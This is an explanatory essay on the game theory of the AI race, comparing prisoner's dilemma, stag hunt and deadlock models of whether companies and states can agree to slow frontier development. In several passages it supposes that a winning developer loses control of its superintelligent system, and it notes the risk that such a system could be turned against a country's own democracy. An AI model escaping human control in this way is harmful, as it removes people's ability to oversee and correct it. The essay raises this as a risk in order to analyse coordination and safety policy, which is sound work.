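# Prisoner's dilemmas and network effects in coordination among AI developers and states

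## What would AI developers and states be agreeing to?

Coordination among AI developers and states means getting competitors to accept common limits on how fast they build more capable AI systems, or on how little they test them. Companies compete for customers and researchers, governments compete for economic and military advantage, and both may keep racing even when their leaders would rather slow down. In July 2026, as more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned for an international framework to pace development, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the industry's view that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk starting one alone. The study of such problems goes back to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on them at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with an interest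 in nuclear strategy. Most of the terms below come from the game theory that developed from this work.

### The parties

Frontier companies are the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models are at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the gap between US frontier companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company that slowed by half a year on its own could therefore go from first to last.

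Developers of open-weight models publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, so an agreement has to reach these developers before release. They also complicate any deal among the leading developers. Axios reported fears among US companies and policymakers that a slowdown at home would give the lead to China, where open-weight models are closing the gap.

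Governments compete with one another and can also bind the companies on their own territory. The United States and China matter most, but others have acted too. In 2024 the European Union passed its AI Act, which *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) calls the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. The paper also says that states, firms and researchers are running several overlapping races, each with its own incentives. Agreements could overlap in the same way. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) distinguishes between what one company can do alone, what companies in democratic countries can do together, and what democratic governments might negotiate with authoritarian ones. It adds that some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support.

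### Restraint and defection

People who say they want a slower race want different things. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies can keep training models but must take enough time to align each one (get its behaviour to match what they intend) and safeguard it, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

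In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, because Lifland thought making the risk very small would take many years. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute goes further and seeks a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The letter had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* covered it.

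Some agreements would slow a developer far more than others. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial in so close a race. A company willing to accept a six-week delay may be unwilling to accept a six-year one. "Restraint" here means anything a party agrees to that slows it down, whether by weeks or by years.

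Defection means failing to hold back when others do. A party can defect by breaking an agreement it has signed, for example by training in secret during a pause or releasing a model before the required tests. It can also defect by never signing. This definition is broader than the ordinary one, which covers only broken promises, because a rival that stays out harms a company that has slowed down about as much as a rival that cheats.

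Climate policy has examples of both noncompliance and nonparticipation. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, but by 2005 its emissions were 30 percent above its target. The United States never ratified the treaty. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) treats compliance and participation as separate problems and argues that a treaty must solve both while still requiring something substantial. The earlier Framework Convention on Climate Change did not meet that last condition. It had nearly universal membership and perfect compliance, but it obliged no country to cut its emissions.

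Parties also need to distinguish defection from ordinary conduct. During the Cold War, Japan and the members of NATO used a committee called CoCom to keep a common list of goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet Union. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) explains that such a list was useful because nobody had to retaliate over exports that were not on it. A promise to "take adequate time" over safety does not specify what would count as defection.

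### Payoffs, dominant choices and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. The payoff is a number representing how good that player considers the outcome. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Real parties have more than two options and watch each other, but the simplified model is still useful because it isolates what each party would want to do given what the other does.

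In the table below, A and B could be two companies or two states. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, with 4 the best outcome and 1 the worst.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T, for temptation, goes to a party that defects alone. R, for reward, goes to each party when both hold back. P, for punishment, goes to each party when both defect. S, the "sucker's payoff", goes to a party that holds back alone. In the table, T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 1.

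If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning that it is better for A whatever B does. The table is symmetric, so racing is B's dominant choice too. Both race and each gets 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, because a party that switched to restraint would fall from 2 to 1. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either party could go from 3 to 4 by racing.

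### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, deadlock

Any game with the order T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker devised for an audience of psychologists, in which two prisoners each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to work out its better choice. The dilemma therefore does not depend on fear of the other side. Reassurance does not remove it either, because if A learns for certain that B will hold back, A can get a 4 by not holding back.

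A stag hunt has the order R > T > P > S. In Oye's version, a group of hunters surrounds a stag, and all of them will eat well if they all keep their places. A hunter who runs after a passing rabbit eats lightly and lets the stag escape, leaving the others with nothing. Each hunter likes the shared stag best, but would rather chase rabbits than wait alone for a stag and catch nothing. The game has two equilibria, one in which everyone hunts the stag and one in which everyone chases rabbits, and each hunter's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Hunters defect only because they fear that others will, so credible reassurance would remove their reason to defect.

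The same technology can produce a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives nuclear weapons as the example. Suppose building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that alone has them takes 2 from its rival. If only one country builds them, it gets 1 and its rival gets −2. If both build, each gets −1, and if neither does, each gets 0. Building is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons is a stag hunt if each side can strike back. Both get 0 by refraining, while a country that strikes a restrained rival suffers retaliation and gets −2. If the rival is going to strike, a country gets −4 by striking too and −5 by refraining, because striking destroys some of the rival's missiles. Both sides can therefore stay at peace as long as each trusts the other to.

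In deadlock, racing is the dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint (T > P > R > S). Two governments that both thought AI's dangers were slight and its benefits urgent would be in this position, and no treaty could improve on it for either of them. Oye cites a warning by the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts who observe conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the two sides failed to act on a common interest.

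Public debate usually doesn't supply enough information to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. Axios called the companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Those reasons show that slowing together is better than racing together (R > P) and that racing together is better than slowing alone (P > S), but both rankings also hold in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, unlike a stag hunt, a company would still want to race if it knew that its rivals had stopped.

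### Public goods and self-enforcing agreements

When many parties are involved, the usual model is a public good. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it, and one party's benefit doesn't reduce what is left for others. A lower chance of an AI catastrophe would be a public good. It would protect even the companies and countries that did nothing to bring it about, so each has a reason to free ride, benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any itself.

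In the standard public goods game, each player puts either a fixed sum or nothing into a common pot, someone multiplies the pot by a factor greater than one, and all the players share it equally. Suppose two players start with 2 each, the contribution is 3 and the factor is 4/3. Each contribution then adds 4 to the multiplied pot and returns 2 to each player. If both contribute, both end with 3. If neither does, both end with 2. If only one contributes, that player ends with 1 and the other with 4. These are the payoffs in the table above. The dilemma arises because a contributor gives up 3 and gets back only 2, although the two players together receive 4.

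AI development fits this picture imperfectly. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes free riders from foul dealers, who gain by hurting others. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, a free rider's defection does not by itself harm those who cooperate, while a foul dealer's does. A developer that keeps training while its rivals pause is partly a free rider, because it benefits from whatever safety their pause provides, and partly a foul dealer, because it takes their customers.

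A government can tax or fine free riders at home, but no authority can do the same to states. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treats this as the essential feature of environmental treaties. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett explains that a state may decline to join a treaty, and that no one can force a state that has joined to comply. An agreement that lasts under these conditions has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member keeps it out of its own interest.

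A state's self-interest in complying with a treaty can include fear of retaliation by other members. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and panels of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The WTO could not force the United States to remove the tariffs, but its rules allowed the European Union to respond with its own. The EU threatened tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus from December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that deadline. Barrett cites this as an example of a treaty arrangement that works, because the EU had an incentive to carry out its threat and the United States had an incentive to give way.

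A government could turn a promise among AI companies in its country into law, but states have no government above them that could do the same. A promise between an American company and a Chinese one would have legal backing only if both governments provided it.

### What changes as more parties join

As an agreement grows, an outsider gains more from the restraint of others. If each member's restraint is worth 2 to everybody, an outsider gains 2 from one member, 4 from two and 6 from three, without restraining itself. In a race, it also benefits because its competitors have slowed down. A growing agreement can even lead states that would have acted anyway to do less. Barrett gives the example of pollution in which each further unit does more damage than the last. Once other states have cut their emissions, a state's own cuts achieve less, so it has an incentive to make fewer of them.

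Outsiders may also lose more by staying out of an agreement as more others join. This happens when members give one another something they can withhold from everyone else, as WTO members do with low tariffs. Members of an AI agreement might withhold advanced chips, access to their markets or the results of safety research. A developer would hardly notice being excluded by one small country, but losing access to most of the world's chip suppliers and customers could ruin it.

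The same agreement can involve both a prisoner's dilemma and a network effect. Barrett observes that when members impose trade sanctions on non-members, every country prefers to take part once a significant number of others do, even though supplying the public good remains a prisoner's dilemma. An AI developer could likewise face a prisoner's dilemma over how fast to train and something closer to a stag hunt over whether to sign. Which effect is stronger depends largely on what members can withhold from non-members and whether they would actually withhold it.

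### Voluntary and coercive routes

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no authority can enforce, such as Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Coercion changes a party's choice through law, sanctions, denial of inputs or threat of force. The US government has already used it on AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. A single arrangement often combines voluntary commitment and coercion. States may agree freely to shut outsiders out of their markets, and the outsiders will experience that as coercion. A law can bind every company in a country even though the treaty behind it is a promise that no one can compel governments to keep.

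## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma usually point to the size of the prize. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024, in a passage that *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces. Aschenbrenner wrote that two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to worry about its dangers would also see that being months behind could mean being behind for good. Arms control would then be very unstable, because "breakout" is "too easy". Each side would be tempted to race ahead for a decisive advantage and would fear that the other was about to do the same. Aschenbrenner added that climate treaties have gone badly, although they address what looks like a much easier problem.

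Hunter Ash, an AI safety sceptic quoted in the same essay, argued in 2026 that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A country that had held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. The formal analysis in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most growth but both sides end up sabotaging each other.

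Aschenbrenner and Ash give good reasons to think racing is better than being left behind. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that racing while others hold back be better than mutual restraint, and that depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of the AI it has built.

### The risk at which racing alone stops paying

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out a simple model of this. Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence. Winning is worth W and losing is worth −W, because the winner takes from the loser. Whoever wins has a chance q of losing control of its system, and that disaster gives both sides −D. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. The four payoffs are then:

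- R = 0, when both hold back
- T = (1 − q)W − qD, for a side that races alone
- P = −qD, for each side when both race, because the equal chances of winning and losing cancel out
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD, for a side that holds back alone

Racing alone is worth as much as mutual restraint when (1 − q)W = qD, which gives a crossover at q* = W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below q* and a stag hunt when q is above it. Ash's figure of 50 percent is right only if disaster is as bad as winning is good. If disaster is 9 times as bad, the crossover is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the crossover is 1 percent.

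With W = 1 and D = 9, the payoffs on either side of the crossover are:

| | q = 5% | q = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| T (race alone) | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| R (both hold back) | 0 | 0 |
| P (both race) | −0.45 | −1.35 |
| S (hold back alone) | −1.40 | −2.20 |

At 5 percent, a side does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gains 0.50 by racing if the rival has stopped, and limits its loss to 0.45 by racing if the rival hasn't. At 15 percent, a side would lose 0.50 by racing against a rival that has stopped, so it would rather stop too, but it still prefers to race if its rival is racing.

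Several heads of AI companies have put the danger near this crossover. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said the risk is not zero and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. The essay concludes that, by these leaders' own estimates, an agreement with China is possible in game-theoretic terms. That holds only if they also think disaster is at least 9 times as bad as victory is good, and nobody has measured whether they do. Their estimates may also refer to AI going badly in general, whereas q is the chance that the winner of a race loses control.

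### How sure each side has to be

In a stag hunt, holding back is a gamble that the other side will do the same. At q = 15 percent, a side that expects its rival to hold back with probability p gets an average of −2.20 × (1 − p) by holding back and −0.50 × p − 1.35 × (1 − p) by racing, so holding back is better if p is at least 63 percent. In general, the threshold is p = (1 − q)W/(qD). It falls quickly as the risk rises, from 90 percent at q = 11 percent to 44 percent at q = 20 percent and 26 percent at q = 30 percent. Just above the crossover, an agreement is possible in principle but survives only if each side is nearly certain that the other will hold back. With several rivals, a side would need to be confident that all of them would hold back.

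Neither T nor R includes the payoff for losing, so a worse defeat does not move the crossover and cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It does make holding back alone worse, which raises the confidence needed to hold back. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at q = 15 percent would rise from 63 to 77 percent. Aschenbrenner and Ash are therefore right that the prospect of defeat makes restraint fragile, even where they are wrong about the type of game.

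*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race between the United States and China a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. It assumes, as people who favour racing already do, that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished, because its own nuclear deterrent might not protect it afterwards. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also endanger the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it against their own country's democracy. These dangers lower the payoff for racing alone. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good even for someone purely selfish.

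Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who accept both its assumptions. A government that expected superintelligence to bring a large but not decisive advantage might want to race without expecting anyone to bomb its data centres.

Even a state that fears superintelligence may build it if it distrusts its rival enough. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds, and would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building was below 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification of a rival's restraint need not be perfect, and can be weaker the more both sides prefer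 mutual restraint to a race.

### When one side is ahead

The W, D, q model assumes that the two sides are equal and that a side racing alone is certain to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions to examine whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. Each of two states either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. A state that pauses is slowed down but can still win. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and both states lose C in a catastrophe.

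Suppose the states are evenly matched and there is little uncertainty about the technology. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 percent of the time. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, because a pausing state still has some chance of winning safely and so preventing the catastrophe. Between these values, the game is a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust".

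The running example fits into this range. Its payoffs are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and −9 for a disaster. Adding 1 to each and then halving them gives 1, 0 and −4, without changing anyone's choices. A disaster payoff of −4 is well within the range for a stag hunt. At a risk of 15 percent, the game is therefore a stag hunt in both models, even though a lone racer has only an 82 percent chance of winning in one of them.

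The incentives change when one state has a lead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, the frontrunner then pauses while the laggard races for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6. The frontrunner has little reason to risk catastrophe because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard will probably lose unless it cuts corners. An agreement would have to give the laggard more than reassurance, since it would race even if it were certain that the frontrunner had paused.

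Roussel and colleagues also find that restraint becomes easier when the loser keeps more. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, two evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches about 0.8, half the earlier threshold.

The paper also argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cites open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. This is weak evidence about payoffs, because it shows that officials worry about catastrophe but not that they would rather accept a rival's victory than run a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter called for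 such a moratorium.

### Companies that watch each other

In all these models the players choose once, but real companies can speed up or slow down at any time and respond to their rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two companies that care only about profit could keep each other to a safe pace without government intervention.

Each of the two companies picks a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, an all-out race, and its capability grows at that speed. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced company. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, no disaster can happen. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and a wider gap never makes one less likely. A company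 that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, each company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both companies race forever. In the other, called pacing, two level companies move forward together along the safety threshold. If one is ahead, it slows or stops, sometimes after a further burst of racing, and lets its rival catch up. Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give a race starting from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk.

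Racing is the only equilibrium when the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is the extra profit growth that both companies get from racing together instead of pacing together. Both then earn more in a race, so the game is a deadlock for two companies that count only profits. Everyone else might still strongly prefer them to slow down.

When the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. For each unit of initial profit, two companies that are level would earn 0.40 by pacing together and about 0.34 by racing together. A company slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by waiting for the rival to catch up and then racing.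 Slowing alone would reduce its profit by about 1.5 percent, so it keeps racing.

Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium when the danger exceeds (1 − g)α, because the leading company then gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never slows.

Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would be high enough to rule out endless racing. But if the companies are already so far past the threshold that safety would take a long time to catch up, the leader prefers to keep racing because the wait would be too long and too risky.

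So far each company has been able to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new AI model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. During this detection lag, a company can race unnoticed and build a lead that it keeps even if its rival then starts racing too. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61 time units in their formula, compared with about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. These units do not correspond to months or years, but an agreement can survive much less secrecy when the danger is moderate.

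If breaking away takes longer to detect, both companies still prefer pacing together to racing together, but each would gain by secretly breaking away. Secrecy has then turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the technology and its dangers are the same. Outside evaluators who could see unreleased models would shorten the detection lag.

### How people behave in a simulated race

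These models describe what rational players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play an online race for money. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The winner got 100 units, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

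The results supported neither of the two hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Participants were no more cautious with a cap of 90 percent than with one of 60 percent, and their risk-taking in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played. In the main regression, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time under both the 60 and 90 percent caps, and 64 percent of the time under the 10 percent cap, which the researchers added later.

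In an exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the regression without interaction terms, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move. In a model that gave each pair its own baseline, the link was weaker and fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Some pairs may simply have played more aggressively throughout.

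The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, participants who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was significant when the regression controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not when it didn't (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of being behind was in the opposite direction.

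The experiment also doesn't test the prisoner's dilemma. A single round is a deadlock, meaning that both players do better when both play Unsafe than when both play Safe. A player got 2.4 for playing Unsafe against Safe, 2 when both played Unsafe, 1 when both played Safe and 0.6 for playing Safe against Unsafe. The prize and the setback change the totals over a whole race. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that two players who are always safe can expect 59 units each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 61 each with a cap of 10 percent, 27 with 60 percent and 7 with 90 percent.

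If players could choose only between always Safe and always Unsafe, the 10 percent race would still be a deadlock and the other two would be stag hunts. But the actual participants could switch between the two during a race, which restored some of the temptation to play Unsafe. A player who made one unsafe move and then matched an otherwise safe opponent would win by half a step. In a nine-round race under the 60 percent cap, that player's risk of a setback would be only about 7 percent.

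The experiment suggests that people in a stag hunt often miss the better outcome, and that one side's unsafe move may encourage the other side to make one too. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because a setback caused by the winner's recklessness hurt only the winner and not the loser.

### Whose risk, whose prize, whose loss?

In the W, D, q model, both sides estimate the danger equally, but real leaders disagree about it. Suppose that A puts q at 15 percent and B puts it at 5 percent. Racing is then B's dominant choice. If A knows this, it expects −2.20 from holding back and −1.35 from racing, so it races too, although it would have joined a mutual pause. Both sides' estimates of q have to be above the crossover before either can rely on the other's restraint. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the same problem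 among companies, where a cautious developer has less reason to cooperate when it expects less cautious ones to get ahead.

The two sides could also race even if they agree that the average risk is high. A side that races alone faces only the risk from its own system. Suppose each side thinks it would lose control 5 percent of the time and its rival 15 percent of the time. Each then values racing alone at 0.50 and faces a prisoner's dilemma. Companies that see themselves as more responsible than their rivals are prone to this combination of beliefs. To turn the game into a stag hunt, someone would have to convince them that their own systems are dangerous.

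Leaders may also value winning more than the example assumes. With W = 2 and D still 9, the crossover rises from 10 to 18 percent, so a 15 percent risk no longer rules out a prisoner's dilemma. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that for a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing, winning could mean the difference between dying and living more or less forever. If losing is less bad than winning is good, for instance because the winner shares many of the loser's values, the game becomes a deadlock at very low levels of risk. But the prize may be smaller than racers suppose, and a small W makes restraint attractive even at low risk. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants to a market can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that some economists think this often outweighs the benefit of being first.

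For companies, I think the most serious difficulty is that they do not bear the whole loss.

Askell and colleagues note that a company liable only for what it can pay may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. If a company counts a disaster as no worse than losing the race (D = 1), the crossover is 50 percent. At q = 15 percent, racing alone is then worth 0.70, mutual racing −0.15 and holding back alone −1.00, which is a prisoner's dilemma. This is an extreme case, because executives and shareholders would also suffer in a global catastrophe. However, Fudenberg and Koh make a similar assumption, and they acknowledge that companies would find pacing easier to sustain if they took wider losses into account.

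The model also leaves out what developers earn during the race. Abraham and colleagues include such interim returns in their own model of competing states. A company with paying customers has a reason to keep up even if it never expects to build superintelligence.

### Which payoffs can change

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. The first is high trust, or confidence that others will cooperate. The other four correspond to the payoffs: a larger benefit from mutual cooperation (shared upside, R), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (low exposure, S), a smaller gain from exploiting others' cooperation (low advantage, T) and a worse result when everyone defects (shared downside, P).

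In the running example, equal changes in these factors have different effects. The table changes one payoff at a time by 0.6 and lists how confident a side must then be in its rival's restraint for restraint to be its own better choice.

| Change | q = 5% | q = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Racing always pays | 63% |
| Shared upside: R rises by 0.6 | 90% | 44% |
| Low exposure: S rises by 0.6 | Racing always pays | 33% |
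| Low advantage: T falls by 0.6 | 90% | 44% |
| Shared downside: P falls by 0.6 | Racing always pays | 33% |

At 15 percent, every change helps, and so does more trust. At 5 percent, only a change to R or T helps, and reassurance alone has no effect.

Regulation and liability mostly lower T and P, because they make unsafe development more expensive whether or not others are doing it. In the example, a fine of 0.6 on anyone who races would turn the prisoner's dilemma at 5 percent into a stag hunt, in which restraint is the better choice only for a developer at least 78 percent confident that its rival will also hold back. A fine above 0.95 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. Customers can have a similar effect if they pay less for unsafe products and more for safe ones, but Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers can judge how safe an AI system is.

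A developer can also make losing the race less harmful to its rivals. In 2018 OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A promise by a likely winner to share the benefits would help the others more, because they would lose less by holding back.

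Repeated interaction also changes the payoffs. A company that expects to deal with its rivals for years has more to gain from their continued cooperation and more to fear from their retaliation, so Askell and colleagues suggest that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt. They add that repetition would help less if AI advanced in a sudden leap, because a company that got far enough ahead in one step would have little reason to care how its rivals responded.

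## Why are agreements harder to keep when more parties must join?

In the two-sided race with a 15 percent risk of losing control, each side had to be 63 percent confident that its rival would hold back. A real agreement would involve more than one rival, and each party would have to trust all of them. The more parties hold back, the more an outsider gains without doing anything. When there is no agreement, extra competitors can also make the race more reckless.

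### Trusting everyone at once

Suppose a company has six rivals that decide independently, and that a single defector would spoil the deal. The company has to be at least 63 percent confident that all six will comply. It must think each of them about 93 percent likely to comply, since the sixth root of 0.63 is 0.926. A company that thought each rival 90 percent likely to comply could join a deal with four rivals but not with five.

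A higher risk of losing control makes restraint easier, but it helps less when there are many rivals. At a 30 percent risk, a party with one rival needs only 26 percent confidence that the rival will comply for restraint to make sense. With six rivals, each would still have to be about 80 percent likely to comply.

Less trust is needed if the agreement still works when some parties cheat, or if the parties' decisions are linked. If it still worked with one defector among the six, 79 percent trust in each party would be enough. Companies under the same national law would probably all comply or all break the rules, so an outsider would be judging whether one government would enforce the law more than what six boards intended.

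The economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran an experiment in 1990 that resembles this problem. In groups of 14 to 16, each person picked a number from 1 to 7, and their earnings depended on their own number and the lowest number in the group. If everyone picked 7, each earned $1.30. Picking 1 guaranteed $0.70. Someone who picked 7 when another person picked 1 earned $0.10. Each player did best by matching the lowest number among the others, so the game was a stag hunt with seven levels instead of two. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reviews this experiment and the many studies that followed.

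If the others will pick only 7 or 1, picking 7 is worthwhile when there is at least a 50 percent chance that nobody will pick 1. A player with one partner therefore needs to be at least 50 percent confident that the partner will pick 7, while a player in a group of 16 needs to be about 95 percent confident in each of the other fifteen.

The large groups quickly fell to the lowest number and stayed there. When the experimenters removed the penalty for picking a number above the minimum, players reached the best outcome in four of six sessions. When the penalty returned, they went back to the lowest number. Pairs usually settled on the highest number if the same two people played together repeatedly, but not if partners kept changing. Other researchers found the same drop to the lowest number in groups of 6 to 14, and Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated more easily than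 groups of six.

Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Players did better when the best outcome was worth more, when effort cost less, and when they had more rounds to experiment. In a two-player stag hunt, letting both players send messages eliminated the failures. AI companies can talk to one another and begin with small commitments. But a company that holds back alone could lose much more than a student who picks 7, and a race may not last long enough for participants to learn from their mistakes.

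Experiments that vary group size often change the payoffs too, which makes it hard to tell which change makes cooperation fail. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, avoided this in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They kept the payoffs the same in every group size for four outcomes: everyone cooperates, everyone defects, only one player defects, and only one player cooperates. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to players' greater uncertainty about what the others would do.

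### The smallest coalition worth joining

A party that is certain everyone else will comply may still prefer to stay out. In 1969 *Newsweek* reported that ice hockey players went without helmets although many thought this foolish. Many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, but one player said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) uses this story to introduce a general analysis of choices in which each person's result depends on how many others choose the same thing.

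Schelling's version of the prisoner's dilemma for many players has four conditions. Everyone faces the same two options and the same payoffs. One option, such as racing, is better for each player whatever the others do. Each player does better when more of the others choose restraint. Finally, if at least k players hold back, for some k greater than one, they do better than if nobody had, even though the rest free-ride. If fewer than k hold back, they do worse.

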